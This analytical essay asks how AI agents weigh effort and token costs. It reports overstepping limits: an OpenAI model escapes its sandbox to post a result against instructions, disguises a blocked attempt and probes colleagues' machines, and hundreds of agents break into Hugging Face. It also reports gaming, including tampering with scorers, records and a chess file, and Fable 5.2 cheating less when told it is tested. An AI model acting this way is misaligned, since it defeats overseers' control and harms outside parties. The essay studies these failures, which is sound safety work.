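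The guesses were least accurate for input tokens, the text that a model reads. Because an agent rereads its history at every step, the count can reach millions even when the solution is only a few lines long. A person estimating how long a repair will take has nothing comparable to count. Some of the error is unavoidable, because the most expensive of four runs on the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

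Lin and colleagues found the same bias with a different method. They recorded agents working without a budget limit on puzzles, searches, software repairs and warehouse management. Then, at every step of each recording, they asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. All five models guessed too low more often than too high on all four kinds of work.

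Agents overestimate their time and underestimate their tokens, and the two mistakes are compatible. People have written a great deal about hours and, until recently, almost nothing about tokens. Garikaparthi's tests and those of Bai and colleagues both included GPT-5, which made both mistakes, though on different tasks.

Training can improve the estimates. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether it could still finish a puzzle within budget, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The model was less accurate at predicting precise ranges. After further training, just under half of its ranges contained the true figure. The improvement also transferred poorly between tasks. When the researchers took models trained on pushing boxes round a grid and tested them on searching for information, the models kept only 17% to 36% of the score they had reached on the first task.

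### Where human and machine effort agree

If the same tasks are laborious for models and people, a difference in effort can't explain much about their choices. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports a correlation of about 0.89 between human response times and the length of models' reasoning, which seems to suggest that the same tasks are laborious for both. An earlier experiment by de Varda and colleagues, with the model DeepSeek-R1 and seven kinds of task, found a correlation of 0.97.

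Critics objected that long reasoning might be mere wordiness, since models can write at length about 2 + 2. To test this, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* compared arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as whether they had two numbers or three, or whether the sum needed a carry. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Wordiness alone is unlikely to explain why, in the larger of the two models as in people, carrying made a clear difference when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words.

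Another objection is that two systems can behave similarly but use different internal processes. This matters to psychologists who want to use models to study the mind. It matters less for comparing effort, which only requires that the two systems do a similar amount of work.

The result counts against the idea that agents and people find completely different things laborious, because an agent that tried to save tokens would often prefer the same puzzle as a person.

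But the correlation only measures whether the two rise and fall together. It would be the same if every puzzle took the models a thousandth as many tokens. Each puzzle also needs a single stretch of thinking, whereas reading four thousand emails takes a long time because the same easy step is repeated four thousand times.

On longer tasks, the resemblance looks weaker. Bai and colleagues compared the tokens that agents used on software repairs with experts' estimates of how long a professional programmer would need. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. Of the repairs estimated to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair estimated to take over an hour, and 11.1% of those longer repairs used fewer tokens than the average short one. The 0.32 isn't directly comparable with the 0.89, which is for averages over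 whole kinds of task. Within a single kind of puzzle, the correlations in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* ranged from 0.24 to 0.91.

Both comparisons use the effort that tasks actually took. An agent choosing a route beforehand has only its judgement of the effort, which may be far from what the route would actually take a person or the agent itself.

### Stated estimates and the costs implied by choices

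Agents often say that work will take much longer than it does. This is a difficulty for the argument as a whole, which depends on agents treating long routes as taking little effort. If they acted on their stated estimates, we would expect them to avoid long routes more than they need to.

The effort cost an agent states can differ from the one it acts on, which we have to infer from its choices. If the agent in the copying example, with its harm weight of 0.5, copies the pages, it is behaving as if copying costs less than $35, whatever estimate it gives.

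Suppose the agent writes in its plan that the copying will take 222 hours, and starts anyway. It may have ignored the estimate, which it might never have made if nobody had asked for a plan. Or it may believe the estimate but not count the hours as a reason to stop. At less than about 16 cents an hour, 222 hours cost under $35. The employee would have to give up more than five weeks of work, but the agent has no other use for the time unless someone gives it one. It can therefore judge a route to be very long and still treat the length as a minor drawback.

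The recordings by Lin and colleagues offer the best evidence that agents' actions don't always match their statements. On runs that ended in failure, the models still thought they could succeed in more than 70% of cases after using 60% of the budget. Such optimism would give them a reason to continue. But in about half of the 1,094 failed runs across the five models, the model said at some point, when asked, that the task was impossible, even though it had kept working past that point in the original run. Stopping at the first such answer would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

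So these models could often predict that they would fail, at least when asked, yet they kept using tokens. This doesn't prove that they treated tokens as worthless. Nobody had asked them to stop if the task looked hopeless, and they gained nothing by saving tokens. An employee paid by the hour and given no budget might also carry on. The user pays the same whether the agent gave the tokens little weight or never considered them.

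Bai and colleagues saw something similar. Their models generally used more tokens on the 100 repairs that none of them managed than on the 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than half a million extra tokens per task, while Kimi-K2 used about two million extra. The amount seems to depend on how developers trained each model, since a fixed human-like reluctance to work can't account for such a large difference.

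*AgentTime* looks more directly at the link between time and action by examining whether coding agents work for as long as a user asks. An agent could fail to do this even if its forecasts were perfect. The paper also cites experiments in which agents had to decide whether their information was too old to rely on. They kept getting this wrong even when they could see time stamps, so knowing the time doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it.

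Sometimes an agent does act on its overestimates. If it expects the next stage of a job to take two weeks, it may stop and ask whether to go on, though it could have finished in minutes. The interruption is annoying, but it gives the user a chance to object. If the next stage is a workaround that the user would have forbidden, the overestimate can prevent it, as laziness might in a person. Developers who give agents a clock and accurate figures for their own speed would then remove this safeguard, perhaps without knowing it existed.

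An overestimate can also do harm if the agent misjudges the intended route, because an agent that thinks this route will take weeks has a reason to look for a shortcut. If it overestimates the work in a workaround instead, it is likely to ask for help.

### Giving up when a shortcut is available

An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 shows how hard it is to tell how much effort an agent has in mind. Goodhart Labs, a group that tests how often AI agents cheat, reported it in *Fable 5.2 Tries Less on Some Hard Tasks When a Shortcut is Available* (November 2026). When a shortcut was present, 12 of 17 runs ended within three minutes, compared with 6 of 19 when there was none. If the shortcut had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time, so the result is suggestive but needs repeating with more runs.

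Unlike the agent in the copying example, this one isn't tireless. The result is also hard to explain with the formula for choosing a route. Rejecting a shortcut shouldn't change the honest route's score, so the agent should work just as long as it would have without the shortcut. Something about the shortcut must have changed the agent's view of the honest route or of the situation.

The shortcut may have made the honest route seem to require more effort. An agent that finds an easy way to fake a result may conclude that nobody can reach the target honestly. Or the honest route may seem harder compared with something so easy. In either case, the real effort would be unchanged.

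The agent may also have suspected a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes another experiment from Goodhart Labs that gave agents an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

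If a conspicuous shortcut makes Fable 5.2 suspect a test, that could explain why it would leave the shortcut alone, but not why it would then stop after three minutes instead of doing the work honestly. Goodhart Labs could check by giving the agent a hard task with no shortcut and telling it that it is being tested. If those runs also ended early, suspicion alone would be enough to explain the result.

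Fable 5.2 doesn't always limit its effort. peralice also gave it a programming task with a flawed grader and a target that was hard to reach. The model moved much of the computation outside the part of the program that the grader measured, and tuned its code to the specific test cases. That tuning took work, so the model can't simply have been avoiding effort on this task.

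## When have AI agents taken a route that a person would find too laborious?

In July 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its own agents put a lot of effort into getting around an obstacle. In one, a model spent an hour finding a way out of an isolated computer so that it could post a result online. In the other, hundreds of agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI would mark a test, even though they already had answers that would have passed.

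### An hour's work to post a result

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what an agent can reach. When earlier models ran into those limits, they "would simply stop and return to the user", but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

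One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model searched for an hour until it found a weakness, then submitted the result. Earlier models had given up on that step.

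OpenAI doesn't say how long a person would have needed. As a rough guess, a security specialist might take between a day and several weeks to find such a weakness, and most machine-learning researchers couldn't do it without help. But a researcher would be very unlikely to try, and would instead post the result to Slack, as instructed, and perhaps ask a colleague whether it should go on GitHub too.

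OpenAI attributes the difference between the models to persistence, but skill may matter as much. It says the earlier models "did not manage to find vulnerabilities", which suggests that at least some of them looked. If a model has almost no chance of finding a weakness, giving up is its best choice even if there is no penalty for effort. OpenAI doesn't report how long the earlier models tried, or whether the new model expected the search to take an hour.

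The harm was small. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The contest probably gained from the model's disobedience, though OpenAI lost the chance to decide whether to publish the method.

Other incidents with the same model are harder to excuse. It found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to a problem it was working on, and tried to get them. When an automatic check blocked its first attempt, it disguised the next one and told the user why. On another occasion, a resource the model had been using disappeared. A person would probably have asked a colleague about it, but the model started searching other machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other OpenAI employees.

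OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them within bounds. The length of a workaround may therefore add to its risk, because the agent may have forgotten the instruction that ruled it out by the time it succeeds. OpenAI doesn't say whether that happened in the NanoGPT contest.

### How training rewarded persistence

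An internal research model led the break-in at Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it trained the model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work" and gives examples of what the training rewarded.

In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site that ran only on OpenAI's computers, and the post's "updated" time had to show a particular moment. The site had no setting for this. A person might have spent five or ten minutes looking for one and then reported that it didn't exist. The agent explored the whole system, took control of the machine and changed the time, which the training procedure counted as a success.

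OpenAI hadn't meant to teach this. It tries to repair faulty exercises, but its training runs are so large that some get through. On 8 May, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It reasoned at length and tried to break through to the internet, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it.

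OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run that had contributed to the model and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. We would expect this if the model was learning that a long search for a way round an obstacle is worthwhile. The increase doesn't show whether the model learned to regard such searches as easy or to carry on regardless of how much work it expected.

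### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

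The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed as intended. It is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified one. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

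The agents were supposed to work separately. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a message asking others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

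The attack itself was quick. Agents found login details for Hugging Face on 10 July and ran their first commands on its servers the next day. OpenAI says that in under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator access across several groups of servers. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

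### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. One of them compared a flag made this way with a real one, and they matched. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks.

They didn't, because they thought the flag alone wouldn't be enough. Their instructions said that they would fail if they used any weakness other than the specified one. Some had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

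Agents that had already seen the flag for their task called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to notice. Hundreds of agents tried to get around this check, which did not exist. They tried to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version, alter the records of their own work and interfere with the scoring. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that many agents were still attacking days after they had found the correct flag, "for no improvement on evaluation score".

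In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken in to obtain the answers. METR's investigation suggests that most were more interested in the scorer. METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said she was surprised by "how obsessively and in how much detail" the agents thought about the scorer.

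These counts are approximate. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model. The investigators found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail.

### What the agents tried before and instead of asking

The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking outside systems was out of scope, but then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

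On 10 July, some agents requested access to private datasets on Hugging Face. A few requests succeeded and others got no answer. The next day, agents began taking private data without permission. The agent in the copying example would also ask first and copy only after a refusal, but the resemblance is limited because at least one agent decided to make its request from a stolen account.

Another agent considered sending a dataset's owner a polite email and asked the other agents for consent. One vetoed the idea on the grounds that emailing a real person from a system they had broken into would be a form of manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. An email would have taken far less work than the attack, so effort can't explain why the agents rejected the email and continued the attack.

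METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents may have had nobody to alert. One noted that there was no user to notify, and OpenAI counts the lack of a "safe exit" among the causes. If the agents couldn't ask for help, they had fewer easy routes than the analyst with the locked folder, who could write to its owner.

### How much work would it have been for people?

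Neither OpenAI nor METR estimates how long people would have needed. The last column below contains rough estimates based on simple assumptions.

| Part of the work | What the agents did | Estimate for people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way out of the NanoGPT sandbox | One hour of searching | A day to several weeks for a security specialist |
| Writing to each other | About 63,000 messages in five days | 1,050 hours, at one minute per message |
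| Getting into Hugging Face | More than 17,000 actions | 283 hours, at one minute per action |
| Reading everything in the transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts | 67,000 hours, at 250 words per minute |

The number of actions comes from an opinion column in SC Media, *Why human speed defense has failed*. The reading time is based on Semafor's estimate that the transcripts are as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. At 100,000 words per novel, one person would need about 33 working years to read them. METR's three investigators had six days, so they used AI agents for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computation.

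A team of people wouldn't have had to repeat all of this, because many agents did the same work twice or got in each other's way, and some crashed their own runs. An SC Media column reports that Hugging Face has said a capable person could have found the same flaws. The column argues that the agents differed in how long they kept going through thousands of failed actions, "at a volume no human attacker could sustain".

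People do break into companies, sometimes spending months on it, but they usually expect money, secrets or political gain. It is much harder to imagine several hundred people doing this to improve their marks in a test, especially if each of them already had the right answer and could hand it in. At least a few would probably have handed it in first so they could finish sooner.

### What the agents wrote about effort

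The agents did weigh their options. One had prepared an experiment that would have interfered with the marking of its own submission. Just before submitting, it estimated that the experiment had under a 5% chance of helping and perhaps over a 20% chance of spoiling the result, and it dropped the idea. This resembles the formula for choosing a route, except that the agent weighed the benefit against the risk of failing its own task and didn't mention the work involved.

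The agents also thought about their budgets, though mostly as something to use. One that became a main coordinator of the attack gave its large remaining budget as a reason to keep exploring and help the others. Agents near the end of their budgets took on risky experiments because they had less to lose. Another agent, with a large budget left, hesitated when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. But it had already seen its flag and expected to fail anyway, so it wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was "rational."

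Like the models that Lin and colleagues tested, the agents presumably gained nothing by saving budget. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent believes there is an 80% chance that the scorer checks its method. If it submits the flag now, it has a 20% chance of passing. Three more days of work might raise this to 25%. If a pass is worth $1,000, the extra work is worth $50. A person whose time is worth $30 an hour would give up $720 over three eight-hour days, so they would submit the flag now. An agent that places no value on unused budget would keep working.

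Ignoring effort still doesn't make the attack worthwhile, though. At the harm weight of 0.5 from the copying example, $100 of damage would cancel out the $50 gain, and breaking into a company's servers surely does more damage than that. The agents must have expected to gain much more, given the harm very little weight, or not compared the gain with the harm at all.

The agents' worst mistake was to misjudge the benefit of a route. They thought that submitting the flag would fail, when it would have passed. An agent that knew exactly how much work the attack involved could have made the same mistake. A strong dislike of work might still have limited the damage, because it would have given the agents a reason to submit the flag and see whether they could stop.

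None of the reasoning that METR and OpenAI published includes an estimate of how much work the attack would take. An agent may have made one that wasn't published, since OpenAI removed the sizes of the budgets from METR's report and allowed it to print only thirty pieces of reasoning word for word. But nothing published supports the idea that the agents compared the work with the benefits of the attack and found it small, and they may never have considered the work at all.

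OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board if they had harder tasks and did more reasoning. Some agents had budgets far larger than OpenAI's customers can buy. A longer run gives an agent more time to exhaust the intended route and find another, so this pattern would appear even if every agent judged effort the same way.

### Shortcuts are a different problem

Most cheating by AI agents takes little effort. OpenAI says that agents usually cheat by finding answers on public websites or in a code repository's history, as GPT-5.6-sol did in the software repair tests by Sun and colleagues. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, language models had to beat a strong chess engine, and some altered the file that recorded the position.

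Changing a file is much easier than beating a strong chess engine, for a person as well as for a model. A lazy person would have more reason to cheat than a hard-working one, and a lazy person who plays fairly probably does so because they care about the rules or the game. A difference in effort cost can't explain why a model would cheat where such a person wouldn't. The argument about effort applies to workarounds like the one in the NanoGPT contest, where the forbidden route takes more work than the permitted one.

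In the Hugging Face incident, the agents could have cheated on the test by submitting the flag they had worked out. This would have taken almost no effort and harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but they thought it wouldn't work, so they chose a far more laborious way to cheat.

Whether a route is a shortcut can also depend on who takes it. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden program and compare the outputs. It found a flaw in this setup, got access to the original and copied it. For an ordinary programmer, finding the flaw might well have been harder than writing the software. Finding it may have been easier for the agent, although OpenAI doesn't say how long it took.

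## Is this specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or something else?

OpenAI wanted its agent to recreate a hidden program, but the agent produced working software by copying it. Researchers call this specification gaming. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its training rewarded the right behaviour. Effort isn't part of either definition, but an agent that uses a long workaround because the work is easy for it may still be an example of either.

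### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It gives the example of a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues, who wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm wasn't touching the block. Picking up one block and placing it on another is fairly difficult, so the arm just turned the red block upside down.

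To rule this out, the reward would also have needed to require that the red block was the right way up and lined up with the blue one. A condition like that is easy to forget. In another early example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.

The two cases seem to have little in common at first, because the robot arm found a shortcut, while an agent that reads four thousand emails to fill a gap in a table does far more work than its manager had in mind.

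But Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly enough to include mistaken assumptions about the world the agent will act in. They imagine a traffic-management agent whose designers assumed that the routing system had no security holes. The designers probably wouldn't have written this down, because such assumptions are usually "details that simply never occurred to the designer". A manager who doesn't forbid reading four thousand emails has left out the same kind of detail.

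The definition fits less well in another respect, because the agent that reads the emails does complete the summary, whereas the robot arm didn't stack the blocks. The agent is gaming its specification only if the intended outcome includes keeping the March figures confidential. That is a fair reading, since the manager would surely have said so if asked, but it extends the term to cases where the task is completed in an unwanted way.

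Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. A small gap in a specification can therefore be harmless until a system is skilled enough to use it. A system that can do laborious tasks easily can expose a gap in the same way. For instance, a company may have no rule against copying a supplier's website because no employee would spend weeks on it.

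### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also go wrong when its specification is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

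The agent could still dodge enemies and get past obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skills. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the raw score can hide the failure. Its standard agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the standard agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident.

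Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It trained alongside an expert bot that always took the right order, and it learned to follow the bot, which spared it from searching for the order itself. The experimenters then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, although it could see that it was losing points. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues don't count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent was no longer doing anything competently.

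Another of their examples concerns asking for help. They gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask a user for two unknown values before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering. An agent trained only on exercises with nobody to ask could perhaps learn the opposite habit, and look for a workaround when it should write to somebody.

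Researchers still use both ideas, though the distinction between them has become less clear. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, contrasts goal misgeneralisation with "goal misspecification", meaning an objective that fails to capture what people want, and notes that a system can have both problems at once. It also treats reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward signal, as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, while Krakovna and colleagues discuss it as one of the challenges of specification gaming. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still uses "goal misgeneralization" as Langosco and colleagues defined it.

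### Effort as an unwritten rule

When an action is so laborious that nobody thinks to forbid it, the effort protects people much as a rule would. People may not notice that the rule is missing until the action becomes easy. Lawyers have dealt with this problem since long before AI agents existed.

#### Public records that nobody could easily collect

In 1989, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether facts already on public record could still be private. The FBI kept "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments. A CBS news correspondent and a press freedom group asked for the sheet on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They wanted only the information that was already public, and argued that releasing it would hardly affect Medico's privacy.

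An appeals court largely agreed with them, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). All nine justices agreed on the result, and seven joined an opinion that weighed the public interest against the "practical obscurity" of the records. These justices saw a vast difference between facts that someone might find by searching courthouse files, county archives and police stations across the country and a single computerised summary of the same facts.

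The ruling covers only what the government has to hand over, and it didn't stop people from doing the search themselves. The facts that were open to the public were protected mainly because the search would take far too long. An AI agent with online access to enough local records might be able to put together much of a rap sheet without asking the FBI.

#### The falling cost of following a car

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, calculated what it would cost the FBI to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. Their figures include agents' pay, running costs and service fees, but leave out the equipment and the time needed to study the results.

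| Method | Cost of 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the cheapest of three carriers | $30 | $0.04 |

Over a long operation, following a car with five others costs about 770 times as much as tracking it with a GPS device. For a single day the ratio is only about 28, because agents have to fit and remove the device however long it stays on the car. The gap similarly widens with the size of the job when an AI agent writes one short program and uses it to copy 40,000 pages.

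The police presumably wanted to know where suspects went just as much before GPS as after it, but GPS made it affordable to follow far more of them. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about 28 days of GPS tracking, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long surveillance had been so expensive that only an unusually important investigation could justify it. The law professor Harry Surden calls such barriers structural rights, and argues that legislators can replace them with legal ones when technology removes them.

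Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for judges, under which a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. The rule fits the Court's earlier decisions. In the 1980s the Court allowed police to follow cars on public roads with beepers, which cost well over a third as much as tailing them with five cars. In *Jones*, five justices objected to long-term GPS tracking. Bankston and Soltani admit that the threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

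The rule was designed for location tracking and would be far too strict as a general test for AI agents. The agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* cost less than a tenth as much as people, so the rule would make most ordinary office work suspect. A large fall in cost is a good reason to check whether a rule is missing, but someone still has to work out whether the cheaper activity harms anyone.

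#### Rules written for human speed and scale

Legal scholars have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) complain that judges and legislators often treat scale as just more of the same. That is sometimes right, but a larger scale can also create new kinds of harm. One of their examples resembles the copying of the supplier's website. A program that collects public information from the web differs from a person reading it and taking notes, though the two may seem equivalent. Most of that information would never end up in one place without the program, because collecting it by hand would take too much time and money.

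McKenna and Hartzog also quote the law professor Ryan Calo, who wrote in 2015 that robots already did many "tasks that people could do, but don't for reasons of cost or preference". Calo thought that automating more of these tasks could cause legal problems by itself. His point is close to the argument about effort, although he was writing about automation in general rather than agents that choose their own routes.

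*Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2023) describes how technology can change the setting people imagine when they discuss a policy. A manager who writes rules about locked folders probably imagines an employee with an evening to spare. The rules may be sensible for that employee but fail to cover what an agent could do in the same evening.

Even an agent that obeys every law may therefore cause harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, warns that existing law may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt imagines billions of agents making quick decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together.

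Kolt also gives a good reason to think this has precedents. Corporations and governments can do things that no individual could, and lawmakers have had to control them for centuries, though Kolt calls the law's record on this mixed. A large company could always have paid a hundred clerks to copy a competitor's catalogue, but the wages would often have come to more than the catalogue was worth.

Effort also limits the people who enforce rules. The police don't catch every driver who goes slightly too fast, and legislators may set penalties with that in mind. Kolt worries that AI agents could detect and punish even the smallest offences, which would change how the same laws affect people.

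Contracts between companies and their customers may also depend on the effort it takes to dispute them. Few customers would spend days arguing about whether a repair was "timely". In *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes*, profhoffman expects customers and companies to let AI systems argue over such words for them, at great cost and with little benefit to anyone. Companies would then change how they write their contracts.

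Occasionally, effort is part of the written rule. McKenna and Hartzog mention the Hand formula, which US courts use to decide whether somebody was negligent. If P is the probability of harm, L the size of the loss and B the burden of preventing it, then leaving out a precaution is negligent when

P × L > B

Suppose copying a website has a 10% chance of doing $50 of damage, which a message to its owner would prevent. The expected damage is $5. If an employee paid $30 an hour would need half an hour to find the right person and write to them, the message costs $15, and the employee could skip it without being negligent. If an agent can send it for five cents, whoever runs the agent would be negligent not to have it do so. Lowering the cost of effort can therefore make people's duties stricter, even though it also makes harm easier to do.

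### A misgeneralised goal or a misgeneralised cost?

A missing rule is a fault in the specification, but a similar fault can arise in what an agent learns. Suppose an agent trains only on exercises in which computation is free and it can't harm anyone. After training, it might give harm a weight of 0.5, as in the copying example, or no weight at all. The exercises can't favour either outcome, because when there is no harm to count, both kinds of agent make the same choices and earn the same rewards.

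Now suppose the supplier's website is fragile, so that copying it does $100 of damage instead of $50. For the agent with a harm weight of 0.5, copying scores

500 − 20 − 0.5 × 100 = 430

Asking still scores 440, so the agent asks. For the agent that ignores harm, copying scores 480, and it copies.

This is much like what happened in CoinRun. Two goals called for the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards, and the agent had learned the wrong one. It is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, so the argument about effort doesn't apply, because that argument assumes that the agent cares as much about the harm as a person does.

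An agent could also keep the right goal but carry over a wrong expectation from training. If it could retry without limit or consequence during training, it might expect 40,000 page loads to use up nothing and slow nothing down. It would care about the damage if it knew about it. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how its environment works, and its goals to the reward function. By that division, a wrong expectation about the effects of its actions is a failure of capability, so "misgeneralised expectation" would describe it better than "misgeneralised goal".

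The distinction affects which remedies would help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers systems that plan with one model of the world and another of what is rewarding. If such a system fails because its model of the world is wrong, a better one should reduce the failures. If it has the wrong idea of what is rewarding, a better model of the world can do more harm, because the system will then pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks copying is harmless should improve once it learns about the damage, but an agent that doesn't care about the damage might only become better at copying.

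Language models may not separate goals from expectations so neatly. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goal misgeneralisation only in terms of behaviour, so a system doesn't need to represent a goal internally. By that standard, an agent has misgeneralised its goal if it could easily have taken a low-effort, harmless route but behaves as if it wanted to finish the task however much effort or harm that involved. This applies whether the agent was indifferent or just mistaken.

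One of their experiments shows how hard it can be to choose between the two descriptions. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earned a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting the now useless shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues say that it had learned the goal of collecting apples and shields. One could equally say that its only goal was to earn points and that it was using an outdated estimate of a shield's value.

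Their Tree Gridworld is closer to the argument about effort. An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop less. The reward was correct throughout. The agent's clumsiness had protected the trees, much as the effort required protects the supplier's website from employees.

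The agent eventually learned restraint because it needed the trees for its own reward. An agent that overloads a supplier's website may lose nothing by it, so it might not learn restraint.

#### Was the training reward correct?

A reward that ignores some of an action's downsides may still have been correct during training, depending on which ones it ignores. Developers pay for computation during training too, so if they want an agent that uses little computation but reward it only for finishing, the specification is wrong from the start. But if no training exercise involves an outsider, a reward that ignores harm to outsiders gives the right score every time, and the agent goes wrong only when it meets one.

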